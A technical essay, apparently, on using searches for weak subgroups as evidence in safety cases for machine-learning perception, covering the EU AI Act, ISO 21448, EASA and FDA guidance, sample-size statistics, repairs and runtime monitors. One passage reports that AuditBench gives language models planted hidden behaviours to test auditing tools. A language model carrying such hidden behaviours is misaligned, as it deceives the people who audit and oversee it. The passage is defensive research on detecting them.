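*Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must reflect the people the system will be used on and the setting it will be used in, including the geography and typical behaviour there. Makers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety, and identify gaps in the data. *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and robustness without setting a figure.

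Two other provisions in the European Commission's text come closer to requiring subgroup analysis. *Annex IV* requires the technical file to give accuracy both overall and for specific persons or groups, and to include signed and dated test reports. *Article 13* requires the instructions for users to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", to give performance on specific groups.

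The collapsed-lung network described earlier was less accurate on patients without a chest drain. Because this is a difference between groups of patients, these duties would require a maker who knew of it to record it. A maker who had compared only men with women and old with young might never have noticed it. The Act does not explicitly require a search for unsuspected groups, but a regulator could argue that a weakness was foreseeable if a widely available tool would have found it.

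Checking for some weaknesses requires sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. A new Article 4a allows makers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. As the amended Act is worded, this permission does not cover high-risk systems in Section B products, so a carmaker wanting to record pedestrians' ethnic origin would need another legal basis.

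### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. In the track tests with reflective clothing, for example, the Honda and the Mazda may have worked exactly as designed and still failed to brake for the dummy.

The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and look for unknown ones. The standard calls a condition that sets off a hazardous failure a triggering condition. Reflective strips at night would be a triggering condition for those two cars, and the tests revealed a hazardous scenario that had been unknown. A search for weak subgroups serves the same purpose, but engineers can use other methods, such as expert analysis or long test drives.

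ISO/PAS 8800 adapts to AI both this approach and the older ISO 26262 standard on faults in vehicle electronics. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs. Its scope includes data quality and completeness, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument.

Completeness for driving systems is usually judged against the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. If an ODD includes dusk and wheelchair users, a test set without any wheelchair users at dusk has a gap. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that subgroups should be based on the ODD for the same reason. Safety experts can then connect each weakness to a condition they have already written down.

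### Aviation

EASA's guidance also uses an ODD, written specifically for the machine-learning part of a system. For a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera, the ODD might list runway surfaces, weather and approach angles. The applicant would use the ODD to select and prepare the data.

In a paper for aviation authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask applicants. One is whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". Others cover how the applicant chose and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. Error rates for specific conditions, such as wet runways at dusk, would help answer the first question, whereas an overall error rate would not.

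*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for such an ODD, but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools or methods for meeting them. MLEAP, a two-year research project, partly addressed this gap. EASA's report on the project proposes a grid for selecting methods to check that data are complete and representative, and to handle rare cases.

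EASA is gradually turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. The third issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human supervision. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

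### Medical devices

The FDA addresses subgroups most directly. In principles published with the Canadian and British regulators, it tells developers to consider important patient subgroups when they plan their tests, and to inform users how well the model performs on appropriate subgroups. Its January 2025 draft guidance also recommends including subgroup results in applications for AI-enabled devices. FDA guidance does not bind companies, but a company that ignores it can expect questions during the review.

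Medical studies usually use subgroups that researchers already consider important, such as those defined by age, sex and ethnicity. These subgroups are a sensible minimum, and they make results comparable between devices. But they would not have revealed the polyp detector's apparent dependence on dyed tissue, or the difference that chest drains made.

### Two German research projects

The KI Absicherung project (2019 to 2022) tried to work out how a carmaker could argue that a neural network for detecting pedestrians is safe. Analysts used ScrutinAI, the visual tool that came out of the project, to find the missed pedestrians and the faulty safety category described earlier.

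In a safety case, the misses could count against a claim that the detector reliably finds the pedestrians most at risk. The faulty category undermines the evidence for that claim, because a miss rate measured on the wrong people means little. The published account describes using the tool to improve a detector, not to persuade an outside assessor.

Researchers from the project's industrial and academic partners also surveyed safety methods in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021). The survey covers visual analysis alongside methods such as detecting unusual inputs, estimating uncertainty and formally verifying a network. The researchers conclude that most methods address only one kind of shortcoming, so a safety argument for a complex system will often need several. In the shuttle sketch, for instance, the subgroup search supports one sub-claim, and the team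 would need other evidence to show that the detector copes with a dirty lens or a deliberate attack.

The second project, safe.trAIn, began in 2022 and dealt with driverless regional trains. Without a driver, a train needs another way to detect people and obstacles on the track, and machine learning is the obvious candidate. But railway approval relies on engineers tracing detailed requirements through to the finished software, which they cannot do with a trained network. The project looked for ways to reconcile machine learning with this approval process.

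Gannamaneni and colleagues cite 2023 rail research among work that stresses complete, high-quality data, usually defined through an operational design domain (ODD). Their Systematic Weakness Detector fits that approach, but their rail experiment tested a publicly available model, not one submitted for approval, so an assessor could use it as an example of the method but not as evidence about a particular train.

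### Approval decisions

No applicant appears to have submitted an automated search for weak subgroups in any publicly documented approval of a car, train or aircraft. Neither German project appears to have taken a network through approval. Vehicle and aircraft makers usually give authorities their safety evidence in confidence, so companies may have submitted such analyses privately.

More information is public for medical devices, because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears. Some of these summaries include accuracy by age, sex or type of scanner. Someone chose those groups, and even if the results are good for all of them, readers can't tell from the summary whether the company also searched for others.

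The AI Act will make only some of this information more visible. Authorities and approved assessment bodies will see the technical file, which reports the accuracy for each group, but the public will not automatically get access. Hospitals should receive the results for specific groups in the instructions for use, but only "when appropriate".

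## What subgroup findings cannot prove in a safety case

Suppose a team searches a model for weak subgroups, fixes the ones it finds, and searches again without finding more. It is tempting to conclude that the model is now safe throughout its ODD. That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The listed properties include every one that matters.
2. The test data contain enough examples of each combination.
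3. The search finds every weak subgroup in the data.
4. An error on an image or object measures danger on the road.
5. A repair removes the weakness and creates no other.
6. The result still holds after retraining or a change in conditions.

None of these premises has to hold perfectly. Road-vehicle standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that a safety argument therefore rests on the residual risk. The team has to show how far each premise falls short and why the residual risk is acceptable.

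Researchers differ on how much of a safety case they expect to quantify. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts from published templates for organising evidence about a network's data, training and testing, then formalises the argument so that confidence values can be computed for it. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) consider complete statistical evidence for a whole vehicle infeasible. They calculate numbers for single components and use other kinds of reasoning for the rest of the safety case.

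### Properties nobody listed

Basing the list on the ODD, as Gannamaneni and colleagues recommend, ties each weakness to a condition that safety experts already consider relevant. That is a good reason to act on the weaknesses the search finds, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. A description of streets, weather and road users could easily omit the reflective strips that defeated two cars' braking systems in the track tests.

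Herd and colleagues divide driving conditions by weather and time of day. They acknowledge that failures may cluster in a narrower condition, such as dark clothing at night, and that their overall estimate leaves out conditions nobody has thought of. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a safety case for detecting a stopped car ahead. One of its sub-claims is that the analysis covers every relevant hazardous miss, and they simply assume this.

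A language model can add to the list, but Zhang and colleagues warn that automatically generated hypotheses may also be incomplete. Another safeguard is a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs. The monitor can't rely on the network's confidence alone, because networks often give high-confidence answers on such inputs, according to the survey by Houben and colleagues.

A team can partly test its list of properties by drawing a random sample of misses and counting how many belong to a known weak subgroup. If most do not, those misses are either isolated errors or the result of a property nobody listed, and someone should look at the images. The test cannot reveal a property that never occurs in the data.

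### How many examples a claim needs

If a detector misses a share $p$ of people, its chance of finding all of $n$ independent people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with zero misses at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero misses among 300 people therefore bound the miss rate at about 1%. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

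Ten properties with two values each have 1,024 full combinations. To bound the miss rate at 1% in every combination, with 95% confidence in each bound, the team needs about 307,000 people, about 300 in each combination, and no misses. If the detector missed 1% of people in every combination, about 50 of the 1,024 would still show no misses by chance. For 95% confidence in all the bounds at once, the Bonferroni correction requires 988 people per combination, or about a million in total.

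Real test sets are smaller and far from evenly spread. Herd and colleagues tested a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100k driving images and compared its results across conditions. Their estimate adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, so that a few cases don't produce an extreme figure. The uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of people.

| Condition | People | Found | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
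|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks precise because it combines thousands of people in common conditions with 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Some conditions had even less data, such as fog at night, where the images contained only one truck and the detector missed it. The raw detection rate for that case is 0%, while the method estimates 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which mostly shows that the true rate is unknown.

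The best reply is that a team rarely needs a 1% bound for every full combination. The invented shuttle bus is allowed a miss rate of up to 8% in each subgroup, and zero misses among 36 people are enough to support that. Failures may also depend on only two or three properties at a time. In a balanced test set, each pair of values occurs in a quarter of the people, so 1,200 people provide 300 examples of every pair, and 2,400 people provide 300 examples of every set of three values.

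This makes the numbers manageable, but it misses failures that occur only when more properties coincide, like some of the minivans mistaken for snowplows in the PromptAttack experiments. Balanced data are also hard to collect on real roads. Engineers would probably have to stage or simulate many of the scenes, and failure rates in simulation can differ from real ones.

All these calculations require independent cases, and successive video frames are not independent. A camera recording ten frames per second collects 300 frames of one pedestrian in half a minute, all with the same clothes and similar light. If frames of the same person always gave the same result, a total of 300 frames of ten people would amount to ten cases. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would then be as high as 26%.

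Zhao and colleagues report a belief that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but they call for further study. The belief may be reasonable if each demand is an encounter with a different person. It is much less plausible for neighbouring frames, so a team should count people or encounters rather than frames.

### Finding a weakness and finding nothing

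One confirmed weakness can refute a safety claim. If the shuttle's detector misses 20 of 100 new pedestrians in dark clothing, its miss rate for them is almost certainly above 8%. The claim that it misses at most 8% of any subgroup is then false, however well it detects everyone else.

Evidence strong enough to refute a claim can be far too weak to support one. The detector found five of the 22 people in fog, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 45% for the share found, well below the overall 65%. The interval would be wider if several of the 22 appeared in the same image, but the result is still a clear warning. Even if the detector had found all 22, its miss rate in fog could have been as high as 13%, so the shuttle's team could not have claimed it was below 8%.

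An empty search supports a safety claim only as far as the tool's detection rate allows. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that a certain kind of weakness exists, and let $d$ be the chance that the tool finds it if it does. Leaving false alarms aside, the probability that the weakness exists after an empty search is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 50%. If the tool finds 90% of weaknesses, an empty search lowers the probability to 9%. If the tool finds only 48%, as PlaneSpot did with planted weaknesses in photographs, the probability is still 34%. A high detection rate is less reassuring when there are several weaknesses. If the tool has an independent 90% chance of finding each of five weaknesses, it has a 41% chance of missing at least one.

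GH-ESD reached 90% on its own benchmark, but only with all other errors removed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may miss failures with few examples in the data. A team therefore shouldn't assume the same rate for its own detector.

A developer can estimate the search's detection rate by planting weaknesses in copies of the detector and running the same search on them. Suppose the tool finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses and nine natural ones. At a detection rate of 90%, there are probably about ten natural weaknesses, one of them still hidden. This estimate is rough, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate between 68% and 99%. It is also too optimistic if natural weaknesses are harder to find than planted ones.

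Researchers who test language models use the same approach, and their experience shows that planting can fail. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours so that researchers can test how well auditing tools uncover them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these models before using them. It set two criteria in advance:

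- A model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it.
- The 95% confidence interval for the difference from an ordinary model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

Only seven of the 13 behaviours met both. If an auditor had skipped this check, a tool that found exactly those seven would have appeared to have a detection rate of 54%.

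*AuditBench* also tests the quality of a tool's evidence separately from the ability to interpret it. In one test, a language model reads a tool's output and guesses ten possible hidden behaviours. In another, a model that knows the true behaviour judges whether each output is strong evidence for it. The distinction matters for vision tools too, because people often misdescribe the groups of images they see. If a tool finds 90% of weaknesses and people describe 70% of those correctly, the safety case should report a detection rate of 63%.

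### From missed frames to collisions

An error rate counts every miss equally, but the danger of a miss depends on how far away the person is and how fast the vehicle is moving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the braking needed to avoid it. For a person standing still in the vehicle's path, their equations reduce to

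$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - v\,t)},$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $R$ the distance to the person and $t$ the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The table applies this formula to the shuttle.

| Distance when the detector finally finds the person | Braking needed at 30 km/h | Braking needed at 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.7 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 4.6 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 5 m | 13.9 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |

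Kaul and colleagues put the limit of emergency braking at about 10 m/s². At 30 km/h, the shuttle could easily stop for a person it detected 50 metres away, but would hit one it detected 5 metres away.

In two large driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. A ranking by error rate could therefore put a subgroup of mostly harmless misses above one with fewer but more dangerous misses. However, the collision check behind the severity scores does not account for lanes or road boundaries, and Kaul and colleagues say the scores cannot replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it detects.

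False alarms can matter too. One detector reported a nonexistent vehicle about 20 metres ahead, and the false detection lasted 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues calculate the total speed lost by multiplying the average braking that such a detection requires by how long it lasts. In this case, the vehicle using the detector would have lost about 26 km/h, although no single frame required hard braking.

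Duration matters even more for missed objects. In Salvi and colleagues' stopped-car example, a tracker retains objects from earlier frames and loses a car only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash, making 14 in a row. Suppose one detector misses each car at random in 30% of frames, while a second finds 95% of cars in every frame and never finds the remaining 5%. The second detector's miss rate per frame is only 5%, but it has a one in 20 chance of missing a given car 14 times in a row. For the first detector, the chance for any given run of 14 frames is about one in 21 million.

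Systematic weaknesses are dangerous because they can cause the same error in consecutive frames. If a detector misses a person because of their clothing, it is likely to miss them again in the next frame. A subgroup's error rate on separate images does not measure how often these repeated misses occur.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates perception failures in different hazardous situations at a junction and finds that their effect on safety depends on the situation.

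A safety engineer can still connect the detector's errors to accidents by analysing the whole vehicle, as Salvi and colleagues attempt to do. They assume that there is a stopped car every 500 metres and, to be cautious, that every miss causes a crash. With a miss rate of 23%, they calculate a crash probability of 0.00051 per frame. At their assumed speed of 40 km/h and ten frames per second, this is one crash every 2.2 kilometres.

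No real car would crash that often, so the cautious assumption makes the result useless as evidence of safety. A realistic estimate would need the chance of 14 misses in a row, which would require testing on video and counting encounters.

### What a repair changes

Retraining a network on one weak subgroup can change its answers on any other subgroup. Chen and colleagues tested this on a bear classifier that did badly on white, sitting teddy bears. They retrained it on 20 new pictures of such bears and compared its accuracy before and after.

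| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Weak subgroups that shared a property with them | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Images that did not overlap with them | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The classifier improved on related subgroups but got worse on unrelated images. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to overfitting to the 20 pictures. The gain on the target is about ten times the loss on unrelated images, so if unrelated images are more than about ten times as common as the target, the loss adds more errors than the gain on the target removes.

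Training on a broader selection can avoid an overall loss. When Chen and colleagues added about 500 images from many weak subgroups, the classifier's average accuracy rose. But average accuracy can rise even when the new model gets some inputs wrong that the old one got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies these errors, called negative flips. An update that corrects 300 errors in a test set of 10,000 and introduces 200 new ones raises accuracy by one percentage point. If many of the 200 involve wheelchair users, the update has created a new weakness.

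Negative flips are most likely when an update adds new classes, which some repairs require. The gaze-direction network described earlier needed a ninth class for eyes looking straight ahead, so engineers would have to recheck the other eight after adding it.

A repair can also replace one misleading cue with another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, cites research in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. If a chest X-ray network stopped using drains to recognise collapsed lungs, it might start using some other sign of treatment.

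Even a successful repair usually leaves part of the weakness. Zhang and colleagues repaired image classifiers using the findings of four search tools. On photographs of land and water birds, the repaired classifiers still misclassified about 10% of the images in the worst group. On celebrity photographs, the error rate in the worst group ranged from 12% to 40%, depending on the tool.

Engineers can protect chosen parts of a model's performance during a repair. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), by Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, describes how a Fujitsu team changed the objective of an existing repair method to update a network trained on car images without making it worse on a particular class. But someone first had to specify which class to protect. A team that wants to protect every subgroup needs a complete list of them, so the problem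 of unlisted properties returns.

After each repair, the team has to repeat the whole search and confirm the results on new images, because reusing the same images every time gradually fits the model to them.

### Updates and changing conditions

Like a new clinic on the route, a retrained network, a new camera, a different city or a foggier winter would undermine the reliability theorems described earlier. Zhao and colleagues point to extensions that allow the failure rate to change, and expect operators to keep monitoring the system in use.

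Herd and colleagues propose updating the estimates continuously. The network can run in shadow mode, in which the vehicle records its outputs but does not act on them. Each success or failure changes the estimate for the conditions in which it occurred. If the vehicle estimates an 80% chance that it is in rain, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

This is better than relying on a single test before launch, but it gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence. Suppose a detector misses 1% of 10,000 people and then, after a change in conditions, 10% of the next 1,000. The combined miss rate is only 1.8%. Shadow mode also needs another source, such as a second sensor or a human annotator, to establish that the network missed someone, so a miss goes unrecorded if that source overlooks the same person.

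Wrong labels for the conditions can also hide a weakness. Suppose the system mislabels 5% of the people seen on clear days as being in fog at dawn or dusk. By the formula of Herd and colleagues, the estimated detection rate in fog would rise from 25% to 61%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.008. They conclude from their tests that such errors mainly blur the differences between conditions and do not lead to overconfidence. This conclusion seems too optimistic for rare conditions. Fog would still rank below clear weather, but an engineer would see a small, precisely measured gap instead of a large one that needs investigating.

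### Who chooses the properties and thresholds

The developer of a model usually decides which properties to record, how small a subgroup may be and how large a gap counts as a weakness. Each decision changes how many weaknesses appear in the report. For example, the 1,086 weak subgroups that Chen and colleagues reported for one bear classifier depended on a cut-off they chose. In the invented test set, a minimum subgroup size of 1% hid the wheelchair users.

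Zhang and colleagues consider fixed error-rate thresholds hard to choose and often unreliable, because error rates vary so much between patterns. But their trend test also has thresholds that someone must set. Salvi and colleagues leave the acceptable rate of hazardous misses to the user and ask a human safety expert to review the result.

This can distort a safety case even when developers are honest. Recording another property costs money, and a newly found weakness can delay a launch. Developers can avoid the expense and the delay by leaving the property out, but a pedestrian may be harmed years later as a result.

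An independent assessor can reduce the problem, and Zhao and colleagues expect such assessors to check a developer's claims. The assessor could ask the developer to fix the properties and thresholds in writing before seeing any results, much as the language-model researchers did with their criteria for hidden behaviours. The assessor could then add a few properties and rerun the search with other thresholds. They could also give the developer copies of the model with planted weaknesses, without saying what the weaknesses are. If the developer's search misses most of the planted weaknesses, its failure to find any in the real model should be given little weight.

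### Uses that the evidence supports

A confirmed weakness is a good reason to narrow the ODD. Salvi and colleagues sorted driving conditions into ten clusters and found that a car detector was unreliable in two of them. One contained dark, low-contrast city street scenes on clear nights, and the other contained certain overcast city scenes by day. They excluded both, and 87% of their validation images remained inside the narrower ODD. The exclusion protects people only if the vehicle can recognise these conditions and stop using the detector in time. Salvi and colleagues assumed a separate monitor would do this.

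Narrowing works for weather and light but not, as the shuttle's wheelchair users showed, for people.

Gaps in the data are useful findings even when nobody has confirmed a weakness. According to Herd and colleagues, the model needs improving if its success rate is low with little uncertainty, and the team needs more tests if the rate is adequate but highly uncertain. For fog at dawn and dusk, they suggest collecting more data or restricting use. The model found only 5 of 22 people in those conditions, so a cautious operator would restrict use first and collect the data afterwards.

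Weak subgroups can also help engineers design runtime monitors, which warn the vehicle when the network is likely to be wrong. Inside the narrowed ODD, however, the monitor of Salvi and colleagues caught none of the hazardous misses, which occurred in roughly 0.5% of images, and raised false alarms in about 3%. They suggest that narrowing the ODD had left little for the monitor to improve. A neural-network monitor caught most of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms in 77% of images, far too many for a usable vehicle.

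*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a monitor that predicts collisions from the internal state of a driving system. The monitor found it harder to flag collisions with objects the system had missed at a low false-alarm rate, though it still picked up some sign of them. A safety case therefore shouldn't assume that a monitor will catch what a detector misses unless the monitor has been tested on those cases.

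Subgroup results let a team describe the residual risk specifically. For the shuttle, an entry might read: "The detector missed 3 of 200 new pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk. We tested it on 22 people in fog, which is too few to support its use in fog. In a trial, our search found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses." An assessor can check each statement and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is impossible with a bare claim that the search found nothing.

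Zhao and colleagues accept that when evidence is limited, an operator may still use a system under restrictions and relax them as confidence grows. The shuttle could start at 15 km/h because at that speed, unlike at 30 km/h, it could stop for a person it detected only 5 metres ahead.
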